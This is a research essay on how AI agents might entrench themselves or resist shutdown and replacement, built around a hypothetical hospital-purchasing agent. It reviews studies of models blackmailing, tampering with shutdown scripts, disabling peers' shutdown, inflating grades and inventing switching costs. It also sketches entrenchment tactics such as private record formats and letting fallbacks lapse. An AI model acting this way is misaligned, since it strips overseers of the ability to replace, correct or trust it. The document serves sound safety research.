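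That is why the agent needs a bargain in which good work earns shutdown. If keeping the bargain is up to the board, the board would be tempted to break its word when removing the agent would do a lot of harm, and an agent that foresees this will keep the clerks in practice. If the button unlocks automatically, the agent doesn't need the board's cooperation. It will take over the staff's work if that finishes its tasks sooner, then switch itself off and leave the hospitals with a fallback value of 60.

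Conitzer notes that people might come to depend on a powerful AI that has never escaped the inner sandbox before it works out how to shut itself down. He suggests building the sandbox from puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve, so that any shutdown comes before anybody depends on the system. People might also fall back on an earlier, less capable AI, if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. That could fail if the AI escaped because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, since the earlier AI might then escape too.

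The puzzles would help the hospitals if an agent escaped, but not if it earned its shutdown after years of good service. Dependence could also undermine Conitzer's argument that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, which assumes that people stop building stronger systems after one has shut itself down. He worries that they would instead restart it behind a stronger barrier, and a hospital board that depended on the agent and had patients waiting would have a strong reason to do so.

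The sandbox would not detect entrenchment either. It works if the puzzles are easier than the dangerous things an AI might do, such as manipulating people, but an agent needs very little ability to let a licence lapse or leave a manual unwritten.

An agent that wants to be shut down may also try to annoy, frighten or threaten people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail. If an agent that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures, people switch it off and change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving than by doing the work. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a slow shutdown, which would cut a misbehaving agent's computing power until it could barely function, without giving it what it wants.

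Both replies work best while people can manage without the agent. If a hospital still has practised clerks, the agent has to threaten a loss of just over 10 units before the board would rather switch it off. Once the skills and records are gone, it has to threaten a loss of more than 70, so the hospital's dependence gives it a reason to threaten greater harm. A slow shutdown would also stop the wards' orders almost as surely as a fast one.

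Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test whether the training process is safe, and then deploying agents with ordinary goals. They acknowledge that the deployed agents would no longer shut themselves down if they gained a dangerous ability. These agents could also have the usual reasons to become indispensable.

If the hospitals deployed a shutdown-seeking agent and came to rely on it, they might want to retrain it to keep running. Goldstein and Robinson concede that the agent may resist retraining, because without its goal it would be less likely to shut down.

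## Resisting replacement by a successor model

An agent can accept shutdown and still resist change, as a shutdown-seeking agent might resist retraining. Replacement raises a similar problem. When the overseer replaces the agent with a successor, meaning a newer or different model, the service continues. The wards still get their drugs, so the agent can no longer rely on the disruption of a shutdown to protect it. Instead, it is protected by the switching cost, which is everything the hospitals lose by changing agents.

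### When the worse agent stays

Suppose the incumbent produces 130 units of value a year and a successor would produce 150. Switching would reduce the first year's value by 30 units, because technicians have to move the records, reconnect the suppliers' systems and check the new agent's first orders by hand. The hospitals would get 150 − 30 = 120 units from the successor that year, so a board that looks one year ahead keeps the incumbent, although it is the worse agent. A board that looks two years ahead switches, because it expects 270 units from switching and 260 from staying.

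If $S$ is the switching cost, then over the first year replacing the incumbent costs the hospitals

$$130 - (150 - S) = S - 20.$$

The board's threshold rule, with the same standard deviation of 30 as before, turns this into a chance of replacement.

| Switching cost | Removal cost | Chance that the board replaces the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 63% |
| 30 | 10 | 37% |
| 90 | 70 | 1% |

An agent could move the hospitals down this table by storing the purchasing history in a format that only it can read, or by signing supply contracts that depend on its own ordering system. Either would widen the gap between the agent and the next best candidate, much as a manager does by investing in assets that only he runs well. The agent might also choose the private format just because it is faster, in which case the switching cost would be a by-product.

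A good successor also makes it easier to remove an agent that has already become hard to shut down. If nobody remembers how to place orders, the hospitals produce 60 after a shutdown but 120 after a replacement. The hospitals' loss from removing the agent depends on the better of these two options, so the agent has to spoil both to avoid removal. A successor helps less in an emergency. If the board has to stop a faulty agent today and the new one takes three months to set up, the hospitals lose a further 17.5 units in the meantime.

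### When an agent would mind

Whether an agent has a reason to resist replacement depends on what its goal covers. If the goal is the hospitals' output over many years, whoever produces it, the agent should welcome a better successor and prepare the records for it. If the goal covers only the orders the agent fills itself, any successor is as bad for it as a shutdown.

An agent might also care about a result without caring who achieves it, but have a goal that the board doesn't share. Suppose the hospital agent, whose goal counts deliveries, expects 10 units if it stays, 12 if a more capable successor has the same goal, and 2 if the successor has a different one. It prefers replacement only if the successor is more than 80 percent likely to share its goal. But a board that replaces an agent because of what it has been ordering will look for a successor with a different goal, so the agent's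 reason to resist is strongest when the board has the best reason to replace it.

The agent may do better by influencing its successor than by staying on. If it could make sure the successor also maximised deliveries, for instance by supplying the records the successor learns from, the expected result would be 12 units instead of 10.

### Replacement without a shutdown signal

A neutral agent never gives anything up to change how long it runs before shutdown. This doesn't necessarily rule out resisting replacement, because Thornley counts only the shutdown signal as the end of a trajectory. Thornley defines it this way partly to answer the worry that a neutral robot wouldn't bother to stay out of the way of cars.

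In his example, a robot that collects rubbish can cross a busy road now or wait until it is clear, and the shutdown signal will come at the fifth step either way. If it crosses now, it is equally likely to earn 4 units, one at each of the first four steps, or to have a collision and earn nothing, so its expected total is 2 units. If it waits, it earns nothing at the first step but 1 unit at each of the next three, for a total of 3. A collision doesn't count as a shutdown signal, so both options last equally long. Neutrality therefore doesn't discourage the robot from protecting itself, so it waits.

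The same reasoning applies to a hospital agent that cares about the orders it fills. Suppose it can earn 1 unit at each of four steps before the signal arrives at the fifth, but technicians have an even chance of handing its passwords to a successor after the first step, without sending the signal. If the agent fills orders from the start, its expected total is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 units. If it spends the first step converting the purchasing records into a format that no other agent can read, it earns nothing then but cuts the chance of replacement to 1 percent. Its expected total is then 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 units, so it converts the records.

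A neutral agent no longer chooses to convert the records if the technicians send the signal when they replace it. Working now earns more than converting the records, whether the agent's life lasts one step (1 unit against 0) or four (4 against 3).

Replacement, retraining and the loss of permissions are therefore all unprotected when they come without the shutdown signal. A broader definition of shutdown would protect more of the board's decisions, but if it included the loss of passwords, a neutral agent would no longer try to keep its passwords from thieves.

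The board can avoid most of this by sending the shutdown signal before it replaces the agent, just as Thornley proposes shutting an agent down before retraining it. This is awkward for smaller changes, because the board would have to shut the agent down just to take away theatre bookings and leave it in charge of purchasing.

Sending the signal first also doesn't stop an agent from caring about what happens after its shutdown. If its goal includes later deliveries, it may spend resources to influence its successor, because that can improve the outcome at every trajectory length. Thornley says his proposal aims at agents that allow shutdown, not at the wider ideal of corrigibility, which also requires them to submit to modification.

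### Replacement without a button press

Utility indifference has a similar gap. Soares and colleagues' correction compensates the agent only when somebody presses the shutdown button. If technicians replace the agent without pressing it, the agent's normal utility applies, and an agent that values continuing to run has as much reason to prevent the replacement as it would without the correction.

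Over a longer period, the correction can strengthen an agent's incentive to avoid replacement, because an indifferent agent ignores the chance of a press and so has more to lose from other interruptions. Suppose that at each step there is a 37 percent chance of a press and, separately, a 5 percent chance of replacement without one. If agents have a discount factor of 0.99 and a payoff of 1 per step, cutting the 5 percent to 1 percent is worth 33.4 units to an indifferent agent but only 0.16 to an uncorrected one, which will probably be shut down soon anyway.

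Designers can extend the compensation to other events, as Holtman did for changes to an agent's goal, but they would have to cover every way people might replace the agent. Pressing the button before each replacement would be simpler. The agent would then gain nothing by preventing the replacement, though it would still use a private file format if that made its work even slightly better.

### How models respond to news of their replacement

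Evidence about current systems comes mostly from staged scenarios. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, which the legal scholar Peter Salib describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, each working as an email agent at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model found emails showing that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe it that afternoon and install a new version, and others showing that he was having an affair.

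The rate of blackmail ranged from 79 to 96 percent across five leading models from five companies. Claude Opus 4 reached 96 percent when the emails indicated that its successor would have different goals. None of the models blackmailed anyone when they were not threatened with replacement. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the models cancelled the emergency alert in about 60 percent of runs on average, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

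The researchers also ran versions in which the model had no assigned goal and learned that a more capable system with entirely matching goals would replace it. The rates of harmful behaviour stayed high. A model that cared only about its goals should have had little reason to object, unless it doubted the assurance. In one run, Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't verify Kyle's claim about the new system's priorities. But it also called self-preservation critical in the same passage, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The study therefore can't show how much of the resistance came from distrust of the successor and how much from an interest in continuing to operate.

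Salib acknowledges that the scenarios left the models few options. Some included emails showing that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Without those emails, he expects many models would have tried persuasion first. The models also misbehaved less when they suspected they were being tested.

The models used blackmail rather than trying to make the company depend on them, and they had an afternoon at most, which is too short to build that dependence. The study is evidence that learning of its replacement can prompt a model to try to prevent it, but it doesn't show that a model would spend years making itself harder to replace.

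Later results are more mixed. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced most earlier findings of this kind to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language, which companies' real prompts rarely contain. Salib had argued that Anthropic's prompts were gentler than those in previous studies because they never told the models to put the goal first.

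Newer models are also harder to test. Anthropic left full results for these scenarios out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that they looked like tests, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In a 2026 follow-up to the original study, Anthropic says it has made substantial progress against the blackmail behaviour. It also describes other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code. Either could make a successor's job harder, whatever the reason for it.

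### Models that protect other models

A board that wants to compare an incumbent with its successor might ask a third model to grade them. Kahn describes experiments by Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz that suggest a problem with this. The researchers gave seven models tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent's work or managing the server that held its files. Doing the task faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown, and the prompts didn't stress any goal.

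All seven models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its scores, changed the settings that controlled its shutdown or copied its files to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other agent's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had a good working history. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the other agent deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another agent was present, in 31 percent of trials, up from 1 percent without one.

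Peer preservation, as the researchers named this behaviour, may be a reluctance to get any colleague removed, which would be much less alarming than the solidarity among AI systems that the name suggests. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that models go easier on agents they have worked well with, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, the rates for humans and AI agents didn't differ significantly.

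Either way, the hospitals could end up with the worse agent. Suppose careful documentation has cut the switching cost to 10, so that the successor would be worth 140 in its first year and the incumbent 130. If the grading model has worked with the incumbent for a year and rates the incumbent's value at 145, the board keeps the incumbent, even though the switching cost hasn't changed and the incumbent hasn't done anything. The board can reduce this risk by using human graders or by measuring delivery times and shortages directly while each agent runs a different ward.

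### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

The clearest real case of people resisting a model's replacement began in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of the protest posts on X. About 13 percent showed that the writer depended on GPT-4o for work. One writer had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, so the figures can't show how common either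 kind of dependence was among GPT-4o users overall.

Both kinds make switching models harder. Somebody who has spent months learning which prompts work with GPT-4o has to start again with GPT-5, even if GPT-5 is the better model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also found complaints in a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts about how OpenAI handled the transition, including the notice it gave and whether the replacement was ready.

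GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It then gave the newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone. By January 2026 only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and on 13 February OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT but kept it available to software developers. Some users were still attached enough to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. But most had already moved to other models, so users' attachment now gave GPT-4o little protection. A hospital board could use the same method by running the old and new agents side by side until the staff have learned to work with the new one.

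User attachment made GPT-4o harder to remove, but nothing in this history shows that the model tried to create it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model intending it. If training made GPT-4o warm because people liked warm answers, it would have been just as warm had OpenAI planned to keep it for ever, and users' dependence on it would be a by-product of that training.

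### Promises to retired models

Developers can also try to make replacement less bad for the model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep every publicly released model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews models before they retire and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. One of its reasons is safety, because in tests Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, especially if its successor wouldn't share its values, and took harmful actions when it had no other way to object. The other reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model and the possibility that models have interests.

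How much an agent would be reassured by having its weights stored depends on its goal. Storage might matter to an agent that wants to run again some day, but it does little for one that wants to fill this year's orders or objects to what its successor will do. Stored weights can help the overseer more directly, because trying the new agent is less risky if the overseer can bring back the old one.

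The first model to complete the whole process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. In its interview, the model said it was at peace with retirement and asked for somewhere to share its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a blog. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* adds that paying users can still talk to the model, partly because so many people love it, but does not promise the same for later models. If Anthropic made it a policy to keep the best-loved models, an agent that knew this and wanted to stay available would have a reason to make people fond of it.

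Older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so, according to *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026). Starlight wrote the essay for Anima Labs, a research group that opposes the way companies retire models, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Training could also have changed how models talk about retirement more than it changed what they would do to avoid it.

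Advance notice of a model's retirement makes it easier for customers to switch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives the earliest date each active model might be retired, such as 5 February 2027 for Claude Opus 4.6, and recommends a replacement once a retirement is planned. A hospital that relied on such a model could use the time to move its records and test the successor on one ward. But if the hospital left that work to the incumbent model, and the model had an incentive to stay in use, it would know how much time was left to make the move harder.

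## What experiments on current AI agents show

Anthropic's staged blackmail scenarios gave models a reason to attack the person planning to replace them. Other experiments test the simpler question of whether a model stops mid-task when told to.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. The models worked in a command-line environment and ran a small program to get each new problem. Partway through, they saw a notice that their next request would run a script to shut down the machine. A model that complied would make the request anyway and never finish the list, while one that resisted might rewrite the script first and then carry on. Thorstad recounts that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept answering problems after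 the notice in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

In those runs, nobody had told the models to allow a shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the message added that they should allow it even if it interfered with their task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction."

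Perez points out that models resisted more when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. One might expect instructions there to carry more weight, because developers use the system prompt for standing rules.

### A drive to finish, or confusion about instructions?

According to ScienceAlert, the Palisade team suspects that the models have a drive to complete their tasks rather than a will to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a more mundane explanation. They suggested that the instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and that it was unclear to the models which took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often included questions about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

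Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the instructions to give shutdown priority and to explain that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. The three models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, then stopped resisting entirely, even when told that a newer model would replace them. The models also always complied when the order to shut down came after they had handed in their answers.

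BlueDot published a small replication from a one-week project sprint it ran, and the results agree with both teams' figures. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs in the original. With the clearer instructions, it never resisted in 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

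These results are evidence against the idea that the models value survival for its own sake, but they are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot would also let people switch it off once it had no more chess to play. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish a maths test, a goal a user gave it a few minutes earlier, is reasoning as the theory predicts.

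The remedy depends on why the model resists shutdown. If it resists in order to complete a task in the prompt, a clear instruction in the same prompt can override the resistance, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed. Such an instruction might not override a goal the model acquired in training. An instruction about shutdown also doesn't cover entrenchment, in which an agent makes itself indispensable.

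### Shutdown requests in the middle of ordinary work

The maths test is a single contrived scene, and newer models may recognise it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) introduces a method that turns any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test by cutting the record at a chosen point and inserting a shutdown request. The model can then stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether it came from the authorised operator.

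The experiment used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Each of seven models received the request in six wordings and at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4 percent of those based on developers' sessions.

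The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. They then planted fake requests in files that the agent reads during its work. The agent makes a mistake if it stops in response to these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
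| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Newer models from the companies behind o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 nearly always stop when asked if they can check who is asking. The tests are too different to show how much the models have improved, because Schlatter and colleagues let models tamper with a script, while Biyani and colleagues only recorded the models' replies.

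Claude Fable 5's results support the explanation that resistance comes from confusion. It ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could, and it stopped for only one fake request. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted in either condition, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests, so a low rate of resistance can simply mean that a model stops for anyone.

In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine, so confusion doesn't explain all of them. Kimi K3, for instance, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. In 12 to 26 percent of failures, depending on the dataset, the model stated that the task came first. In 18.5 percent of the remaining failures in developers' sessions, the model was simply muddled and chose the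 command for postponing after agreeing to stop. Stated reasons may also differ from real ones, and in about half of the SWE-bench failures the model gave none.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. The judges gave the developers' sessions an average score of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts from real use, and scored both benchmarks at about 0.95 or higher. The developers' sessions are therefore the better guide to ordinary behaviour, provided the tested models spot tests about as well as the judges do.

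### A board that never asks

In both sets of experiments, somebody has already decided to shut the agent down. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. An entrenched hospital agent would get the same score without manipulating anyone if its operator never requested a shutdown because the hospital depended on it.

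The tests also leave out the harm a shutdown would do to people. A stopped model leaves a maths test or a bug fix unfinished, and nothing it did earlier affects how well people can manage without it. Each of Biyani and colleagues' tests covers a single request, whereas clerks lose their skills over months. A model's score, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether it would let those skills fade.

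Biyani and colleagues suggest that future experiments let agents influence whether and when a shutdown request arrives, for example by putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment. That would detect tampering, but detecting entrenchment would also require an overseer who would lose something if the agent were shut down.

### The closest existing studies

No published experiment appears to test whether agents withhold documentation, or weaken people's ability to manage without them, in order to avoid shutdown. The nearest study tests what models *claim* about the cost of replacing them.

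Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to 5 percentage points better on standard tests. Each model advised on every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model could consistently recommend keeping the old system because switching has costs, so the researchers counted only reversals, in which a model opposed the upgrade as the system in use but supported it as the replacement.

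More than half of the 23 models reversed themselves in over 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 78 percent for a fast version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering, 61 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning lowered the rate. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 70 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 percent at the highest.

When cast as the system in use, biased models often cited switching costs and operational risks that were not in the scenario, but they called such costs negligible when cast as the replacement. They did this most when the new system was less than 2 points better, a margin small enough for a minor invented cost to change the decision.

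In the hospitals, a false claim of this kind could protect an agent as effectively as real entrenchment. If the true switching cost is 30 and the agent persuades the board that it is 90, the chance of replacement falls from 37 to 1 percent. But the true cost is still 30, and the board can check the claim by asking somebody else. The study also can't distinguish self-preservation from advocacy for an assigned role, because a model in the role of the replacement argues for itself too.

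Studies of handovers between agents measure how much extra work it takes to replace one agent with another, but they don't test the agents' motives. *Handoff Debt* (2026) looks at coding agents that take over a task another agent left half done. If the new agent has only the code, it repeats tests and has to work out again what the old one intended. Structured notes help most once the old agent has test results that the code doesn't show.

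A second handover study, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), suggests that agents can leave poor notes without trying to make themselves indispensable. The agents had to discover the rules of unfamiliar simulated worlds and leave notes for their successors. Performance dropped at the handover for all six models. For four of them, a chain of eight agents ended up performing about as well as a single agent with its own memory did after four attempts, and the other two did worse. The notes fell short because the agents writing them hadn't yet worked out the rules.

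Dependence among users is better documented, but again without any link to shutdown. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents and found unhealthy dependence in 54, only 5 of which involved the more autonomous agents that take over whole tasks. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users reported that their AI companions said they needed the user, and that some claimed no one else understood the user. Such statements would make a companion harder to give up, but the interviews can't show whether companions would stop making them if users were unable to leave. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found that AI assistants give low to moderate support to people's agency, and suggests that training them to follow instructions may be partly responsible. Any resulting dependence would then be a by-product of that training.

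### An experiment that could separate the two kinds of entrenchment

Researchers could test for strategic entrenchment directly by varying only whether the fallback affects the agent's survival. Suppose an agent orders supplies for simulated hospitals over twenty simulated months, and earns the same reward for each order in every version of the experiment. Each month it can also spend a small, fixed amount of effort on the fallback, by updating the manual or letting a simulated clerk place some orders. In the tenth month, a board decides whether to shut the agent down, and the agent knows from the start how the board will decide.

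| Version | Chance of shutdown if the agent maintains the fallback | Chance of shutdown if the fallback lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | 37% | 1% |
| Fixed, high | 37% | 37% |
| Fixed, low | 1% | 1% |
| Reversed | 1% | 37% |

An agent that entrenches itself strategically should maintain the fallback less often in the linked version than in either fixed version. The experiment needs both fixed versions because an agent that expects a short life has less use for a manual, even if it isn't trying to entrench itself. If the agent is responding to the incentive and not just to the mention of shutdown, it should maintain the fallback more often in the reversed version.

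Suppose, for illustration, that the fallback lapses in 40 percent of runs in both fixed versions and 60 percent in the linked one. Then about two-thirds of the lapses in the linked version are a by-product, since they would have happened anyway, and the other third are strategic. With 200 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 10 points.

The researchers should test the fallback by removing the agent, giving its notes to a clerk or another model, and measuring how many orders go wrong, rather than relying on the agent's own account. If the notes fail at the same rate in every version, that suggests a lack of ability or effort. The researchers should also repeat the linked version with an explicit instruction that the board must always be able to manage without the agent. If the difference disappears, designers have a simple remedy, at least for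 entrenchment they can describe in advance.

Stating the chances would make the experiment look like a test. A more natural version could use recorded sessions with developers, as Biyani and colleagues did. In half of them, a message from the team's manager would say that the team will switch to a different agent as soon as the handover notes are complete. In the other half, the message would say that the team will switch at some point this month whether or not the notes are complete. The researchers would then give each set of notes to a successor and measure how much extra work it has to do. This version would be cheap enough to run on every new model and could reveal withheld documentation, but a single session is too short to show whether people's skills fade.

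### Two models withdrawn overnight

One recent large-scale case provides evidence about what people lose when an AI model is removed. On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it couldn't verify customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

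The known losses come from scattered reports, and nobody seems to have published a total. The technology site ServeTheHome described a software project that stopped because the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. The Free Press Journal reported that subscribers lost most of the free access Anthropic had promised until 22 June, and that they could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 when it came back on 1 July. Anthropic had also added a stricter security filter, which it admits blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

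These losses look small for the removal of such capable models, mainly because users could switch to similar ones. Suppose the hospital agent had run on Fable 5 and produced 150 units a year, and would have produced 130 on Opus 4.8. Without Fable 5, the hospitals would have lost 20 units a year, plus the trouble of switching, even if their clerks no longer knew how to place orders. If the directive had covered all of Anthropic's models and the hospitals had no other supplier, output would have dropped to the fallback value of 60, a loss of 90. The withdrawal shows that removing one new model does little harm while similar ones remain. It is not evidence that people could easily manage without AI agents, or without a particular agent that had run their wards for five years.

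The case also differs from the threshold rule, in which the hospitals' board weighs its own losses. The US government ordered this removal on national security grounds, but most of the immediate disruption fell on Anthropic and its customers. An agent that made itself indispensable to a hospital would get little protection if the decision belonged to a regulator who gave the hospital's losses little weight.

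Customers' losses may still have influenced how quickly the models returned. The government let Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were given access. Selected partners had received Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, where its absence might have mattered most. But Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocks the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, so the government may have let the models return because it got the repair it wanted.
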